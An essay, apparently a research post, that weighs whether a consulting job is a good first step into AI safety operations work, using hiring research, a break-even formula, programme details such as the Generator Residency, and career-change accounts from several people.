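Choosing the candidate with the most years of experience is barely better than choosing at random. This finding reflects how long people have worked, not what they did, so experience could still be useful. But it gives an employer little reason to think that eight years in consulting are much better than five. It is also consistent with one AI safety organization's report that people with strong operational CVs did surprisingly badly in its work trials.

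The figures in the table are averages, and structured interviews predict performance much better in some settings than in others. In about one setting in ten, their correlation with performance is below 0.18. For work samples, the equivalent figure is 0.21, so they are a little less likely to predict very poorly. A small nonprofit can't easily find out how well its own interviews predict performance, which is a reason to use both methods.

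Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and job knowledge tests don't suit jobs where people learn the necessary skills after they start. A nonprofit that plans to teach a former consultant about AI safety shouldn't reject the person for failing a test on the subject. It could instead give every candidate the same background reading before the work test and see who uses it well.

Some psychologists think the new estimates depend on too many subjective choices, especially the lower figure for tests of general mental ability. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply, stresses that a method is different from the quality it measures, so two structured interviews can measure quite different things. For example, an interviewer who asks candidates to break down a business problem may partly be measuring how many cases they have practised, which would favour former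 consultants.

### From companies to AI safety organizations

The research on consulting projects is the hardest to apply to AI safety organizations. It supports the idea that better management can make an organization more productive, but a good operations manager from a start-up or a charity might introduce the same practices. The researchers also measured output that customers pay for, whereas most nonprofits give their work away.

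The Swedish study looked at former consultants, and the average firm in it had about 25 employees, similar to many AI safety nonprofits, although larger firms were more likely to hire former consultants. But the study has the same measurement problem. If a former consultant helps a nonprofit run twice as many fellowships with the same staff, that resembles the gains in Sweden, but value added per employee doesn't measure whether those fellowships reduce the risk from AI.

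The size of the decline among star analysts probably doesn't apply to consultants, because the analysts kept doing the same job while most consultants would be starting a different one. The reasons for the decline are easier to apply, since a nonprofit can ask candidates how much of their best work depended on their firm's analysts, experts and reputation, and what they have achieved without that support.

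The hiring research applies most widely because it covers many jobs and employers. Hiring methods probably rank in a similar order in AI safety, though candidates can now use AI to complete a work test at home, so a supervised test may be more reliable. It will be hard to check how well any method works for jobs such as chief of staff, because feedback on strategy is scarce.

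## Is a consulting firm still a sensible first step, and how can a consultant move now?

For a student who wants to work in AI safety, a consulting job is a reasonable backup but usually a worse first step than a good job in the field. Consulting makes more sense if the student expects well over a decade of useful work ahead. Someone already at a consulting firm instead needs to find their next job without losing too much time or income.

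### How much two years at a firm must add

Suppose a graduate has T years left in which their work can still affect how AI turns out. Starting in AI safety now gives them T years of work. Spending s years at a consulting firm first leaves T − s years, each worth m times as much as a year would be if they had started now. The firm is the better choice only if m(T − s) is greater than T, which means m must be greater than T/(T − s).

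| Useful years left | Break-even m after 2 years at a firm | Break-even m after 4 years at a firm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | Impossible |
| 5 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 15 | 1.15 | 1.36 |

If five useful years remain, two years at a firm are therefore worthwhile only if they make the graduate's later work at least 67% more valuable. If fifteen remain, the threshold is 15%. Staying four years, about the minimum for becoming a manager, makes little sense with only five years left.

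A graduate who is unsure about the horizon should compare the average years of direct work with and without consulting, rather than take the midpoint of 1.67 and 1.15. With even odds on five and fifteen years, the average is ten years without consulting and eight after it, so the break-even point is 1.25. If each year counts three times as much on the short horizon, because fewer people will have had time to help, the break-even point rises to 1.36.

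The formula assumes that someone who goes straight into direct work is equally useful every year. This biases the comparison against consulting because, as Richard Ngo pointed out, new graduates need a lot of supervision at first. If the first year of direct work is worth nothing overall and a former consultant is useful immediately, the break-even points fall to 1.33 and 1.08.

But that first year may be getting shorter. Kairos used to think its most promising participants took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months (Kairos, 2026). The estimate covers only those participants, and Kairos has an interest in showing that early-career training works quickly.

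Nobody has measured m. A 15% advantage seems plausible for a graduate whose alternative is a job with little training. A 67% advantage over someone who spent the same two years in the field is much less plausible, particularly for soft ops. 80,000 Hours also doubts that consulting builds more useful career capital than a good nonprofit job.

### Missing offers, savings and staying too long

The student may have only a consulting offer. Suppose a search for a direct job has a one-in-four chance of success, and failure means two years of unrelated work that teaches nothing useful. To be the better choice, consulting then has to make later work only 17% more valuable if the student has five useful years left, or 4% if they have fifteen. Accepting the offer is probably right in that position.

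But some people who plan to spend two years at a consulting firm never leave. They may get used to the salary, lose interest in AI safety or fail to find a job in the field. If joining the firm adds a 30% chance of never moving to AI safety, the break-even point on the fifteen-year horizon rises from 1.15 to 1.65. On a long horizon, this risk matters much more than the two years spent at the firm. A student who accepts an offer could set a date for applying to AI safety jobs and keep in touch with people in the field until then.

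Being able to save money is a reason to start in consulting, though perhaps a weaker one than students expect. Kairos advertises base salaries of $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

A consulting firm's name also helps if AI safety doesn't work out. Someone who finds after a year that they dislike the field, or whose employer loses its funding, will probably have an easier time getting a job elsewhere with McKinsey on their CV.

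### Start-ups, junior operations jobs and the Generator Residency

A fast-growing start-up offers the kind of experience that 80,000 Hours lists first for running AI safety organizations. But a new graduate can't easily tell which start-ups will grow or have good managers.

Consulting firms are more predictable. Briefly's *I left my job at BCG to found an AI startup* quotes a founder who started a company at 19, closed it within months and later worked at BCG. The founder recommends consulting to young graduates because they "learn business within two years", including how to present and how to write to chief executives.

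A junior operations job at an AI safety organization teaches someone about the field from the first week. Generalists at Kairos have recruited mentors, reviewed applications and helped to check grant proposals, according to a Kairos advert. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, later grew to 12 and aimed for 18 by the end of the year. Someone who joined in February would already be one of its longest-serving employees, and might manage people sooner than an analyst at Bain would.

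Fast growth is also a risk for junior staff. One commenter on Kairos's plans warned it to be ready to fire people if it expanded too quickly. Before accepting a job at a fast-growing organization, a graduate should ask who would manage them and how long its funding will last. Kairos has $50 million for two years, which few of its peers can match.

The Generator Residency is a three-month programme in Berkeley for people who want to become generalists. Kairos runs it with Constellation, which provides the office space. They planned for 15 to 30 residents, and 27 joined the first cohort in summer 2026, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Residents received $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel.

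Residents were to spend the first few weeks pitching projects and meeting people in the field, then carry out a project with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. Some could continue for another three months. Several residents chose work that would suit a former consultant. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to the founder of a new organization and mostly worked on recruiting. Eliana Du worked as chief of staff to a team leader at Constellation, a job that included answering email and helping search for a chief executive. Andrew Wei worked on recruiting and strategy at METR.

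It is too early to judge the results. The organizers hope that most residents who want a full-time job will have one by August 2027, 12 months after the programme ends. Kairos calls the first cohort successful but gives no placement figures. By November, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed two programmes that had come out of the residency: a fellowship for senior security professionals and an intensive course for technical people moving into policy. Starting a programme is an achievement, but it doesn't show how many residents were hired.

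The timing is also awkward for a student with a consulting offer. Applications for the first cohort closed on 27 April, months after most firms would want an answer. The residency ran from 15 June to 28 August, so a graduate could do it before starting at a firm in the autumn, but the organizers may prefer applicants who are free to take an AI safety job afterwards.

Other programmes for generalists are newer still. Gen Stream, in London, is aimed at people early in their careers and warns applicants that a cohort may not run. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, and SPAR, a large research training programme run by Kairos, now has a category for generalist projects. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500, so perhaps one applicant in eleven or twelve got in.

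### What AI does to a consultant's training

AI can now do much of the research, spreadsheet work and slide-making that analysts learn from. If consulting firms need fewer analysts, or give them less practice, two years at one may teach less than it used to.

Several reports from 2026 suggest that firms are cutting back on junior staff. PwC's US chief executive, Paul Griggs, said in August that the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists, though he is still sending his own children into consulting (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). In June, Colliander (2026, *Konsultbranschen tvärbromsar*) reported a ManpowerGroup survey in which consulting firms' expected net hiring was 42% lower than a year earlier. The survey asked 115 firms about their plans, so it doesn't measure jobs lost.

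There is less reporting on the big strategy firms. *AI重塑咨询* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports that McKinsey has laid off staff and started testing how well students work with AI when it recruits on campus. Leading firms have also frozen starting pay for graduates, which suggests they aren't struggling to attract applicants.

Capgemini greatly increased its US university hiring while other companies cut back. Lorica (2026), in *Why One Consulting Giant Increased Graduate Hiring Tenfold*, interviewed an executive there about the reasons. Capgemini is a counterexample to the idea that every consulting firm will stop hiring graduates, though the tenfold increase may have started from a very small number, and the company does far more technology work than McKinsey or Bain.

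Clients are also pressing firms over how they charge. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes companies demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four. Suppose a firm charges $200 an hour for an analyst who spends 40 hours on a market study, and AI cuts this to eight hours. The firm's income from the study falls from $8,000 to $1,600 if it bills by the hour, but it can keep the saving if it charges a fixed price. In both cases, the analyst gets eight hours of practice instead of 40.

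How much the analyst learns depends on how they spend the other 32 hours. They could interview clients, which would be better preparation for a chief-of-staff job than building another spreadsheet. They could also end up checking AI output on three more projects, or the firm could hire fewer analysts.

Firms seem to know that they have to change their training. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the Big Four are restructuring their graduate programmes because of AI. Some consulting firms are considering more office days for junior staff because they want "human" skills to make up more of the job once AI handles routine analysis and documentation, according to *AI-effekten på konsultbolag* (Stenlund, 2026). Junior staff might learn more by sitting near experienced colleagues, though it is too early to know.

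Fast synthesis, structured problem solving and client management are the three skills that consultants most often hope to bring to AI safety. AI devalues fast synthesis the most, because a model can draft a good briefing in minutes. Structured problem solving loses some value too, since a model can draft an issue tree and do the calculations, but choosing the right question still takes judgement. Client management probably keeps the most value.

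Client management is also the skill that analysts practise least. Unless firms bring junior staff into client meetings earlier, analysts will lose the work they used to learn from to AI and get nothing better in its place. A student with an offer could ask recent analysts how many client meetings they led in their first year, and how much of their week they spent checking AI output.

Junior jobs in AI safety are exposed to this too. Kairos has had to automate much of its operations and applicant screening to cope with demand. A graduate who only processes forms there will learn no more than one who only formats slides at a consulting firm.

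### What the move costs a working consultant

For a consultant who could get an AI safety job now, waiting a year for a promotion is worthwhile only if it makes later work 25% more valuable when five useful years remain, or 7% when fifteen remain, by the same formula with s = 1. Becoming a project lead might well add 7%, because it brings the first real experience of managing a team, but it is less likely to add 25%.

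Most consultants don't have that choice yet, because they first have to find a job. They can begin while still employed.

| Route | Cost | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory services | Usually free; from a half-hour call to a six-week programme | Introductions, job leads, help with applications |
| Short courses | About 30 hours for BlueDot's | Basic context and contacts |
| Workshops | A few days, sometimes fully funded | Meetings with possible employers |
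| Published writing | Several evenings, unpaid | Work that isn't confidential |
| Part-time contracts | Evenings, weekends or leave; sometimes paid | References from people in the field |
| Work tests | About one to four hours each, often paid | Direct evidence of skill |

The fullest record of these costs comes from Jim Chapman, the urban planning consultant. Chapman (2025) broke down the 740 or so hours spent between late 2023 and December 2024 by activity:

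| Activity | Share of time | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|
| Career coaching and courses | 27% | 200 |
| Conferences and 136 one-to-one conversations | 18% | 133 |
| Podcasts, videos and papers | 23% | 170 |
| 21 job applications | 11% | 81 |
| Trying to start an organization | 10% | 74 |
| Contract work | 11% | 81 |

All 21 of Chapman's applications failed. Three employers told him how many people had applied: 130 for a chief-of-staff job, 170 for an operations lead and 372 for an operations manager. In the first four months of 2025, he applied for another 27 jobs, took seven work tests and had eight interviews. After 50 rejections in all, he became operations director at MATS in June 2025, according to *[UPDATE] From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*.

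Chapman doesn't think the search made him much better at operations, and he already had the skills he offered MATS when he began it. The search gave him an understanding of the field and people in it who could vouch for him. Three of his references came from it, including one from a contract to draw up the Centre for Effective Altruism's first operations budget. MATS's two leaders knew, or knew of, all the organizations he had worked with during the search. This fits what employers say about context and personal connections, but it also means that a capable manager spent more than a year becoming known to them.

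A former school principal and freelance consultant, also coached by Consultants for Impact, describes a similar experience in *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background*. During a self-funded year, he logged more than 170 actions, such as submitting an application or attending an event. Someone he met at a conference later became his career adviser and referred him to his eventual employer, Successif, which helps professionals move into AI safety. He admits that his account may overlook people who tried similar things and failed.

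Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months volunteering to redesign websites for two AI safety projects, while treating her paid work as a side project. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract (Marais, 2026, *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*). One commenter replied that if generalists were really in demand, they wouldn't have to work unpaid for months, and suggested that the field is short only of *highly skilled* ones.

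None of these three people was a management consultant, and a former engagement manager might find a job faster. But someone who works 60 hours a week and can spare eight more would still need 92 weeks to put in Chapman's 740 hours.

A consultant could start with a much smaller test while still earning a salary. A 30-hour course, 20 half-hour conversations, a 40-hour project and five applications at about four hours each would take 100 hours, or roughly three months at the same pace. If nobody has offered an interview or a contract by then, the consultant can ask the people they have met what is missing before spending another 600 hours.

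#### Choosing what to produce

Marais had often heard that she should write publicly, but doubted it was a good use of most people's time. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed and thought candidates should instead "clearly demonstrate success in the thing you are trying to get hired for". He made a partial exception for jobs such as recruiting, where a good article may be one of the better ways to show skill.

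For a consultant, this probably means doing a small piece of real work and publishing a short account of it. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* lists projects that the Generator residents didn't have time for, including ways to improve the field's data on its own programmes. Someone who interviews eight nonprofits about how they onboard managers, then publishes a two-page guide that two of them adopt, has shown more of what they can do than someone who writes an essay on AI risk.

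Part-time contracts are better still, because someone in the field sees the work. But unpaid work can drag on, and Marais had heard rumours of people being exploited because they cared about the cause. Consultants who volunteer should agree at the start on what they will deliver and when they will finish, as they would with a client. They should also check whether their firm allows outside work.

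Workshops may suit people with demanding jobs. Kairos thinks short, in-person events are the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to move into the field. Two Generator residents organized the Lateral Workshop, a funded programme for experienced professionals. It ran from a Friday to a Sunday in September 2026, so a consultant based nearby would have needed one day of leave. The organizers promised support afterwards and information about grants for changing careers.

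Consultants can prepare for applications much as they did for case interviews. *Career lessons from twelve years of jumping around* describes how its writer, a former scientist, practised with almost everyone in a business school's consulting club before an interview at McKinsey, the only firm that offered one. The writer later got help with a CV and mock interviews when applying for an AI policy fellowship.

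### How an employer can test a consultant and teach context

Chapman earned $1,510 for 27 hours of work tests in 2025, or about $56 an hour. At $60 an hour, an employer could give ten candidates a two-hour test for $1,200, then pay the best three a total of $4,320 to do a three-day project each. The whole process would cost about $5,500, which is less than three weeks' pay at the bottom of Kairos's range for generalists. Staff would also need time to read the work, but far less than a bad hire would take up.

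A three-day work trial is short enough for a consultant to do while on leave. The research company MxSchons used three-day trials to assess machine-learning consultancies for AI safety work. Five of the eight that finished got at least a conditional recommendation, and three scored above 90%. These were technical firms, and the scores don't show how well they would have done on a longer project, but the trials did distinguish between them.

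For an operations job, the project should be one the organization needs. The employer could give the candidate its hiring records and some background reading, then ask why good applicants keep dropping out. On the second day, a staff member could mention that the founders disagree about whether to grow at all. A strong candidate would ask about that disagreement before recommending a faster hiring process.

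If the result is promising, a contract of a month or two is a safer next step than a permanent job. A commenter on Marais's post suggested hiring people for short assignments such as streamlining recruitment. Chapman did a budget for the Centre for Effective Altruism on this basis after it had met him as an applicant. The centre didn't hire him for the job he wanted, but he got a reference. A consultant would have to leave the firm or arrange unpaid leave to do this full time, so the employer should pay properly and say early on what would lead to a permanent offer.

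A new hire can learn context from decisions the leader is making anyway. The new hire writes down a choice, such as which of two fellowship applicants to accept, and the main reason for it before hearing the leader's view. The leader then explains where they differ. This adds perhaps ten minutes to each decision. At eight decisions a month, they would have 16 to review after two months, and the leader could stop checking the kinds that the new hire consistently gets right.

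Former consultants and researchers can teach each other. Joe Hajj, one of the Generator residents, interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and found that new managers typically get no training. A former engagement manager could help a researcher prepare for a difficult performance review, and the researcher could explain why the team turned down a lab's money.
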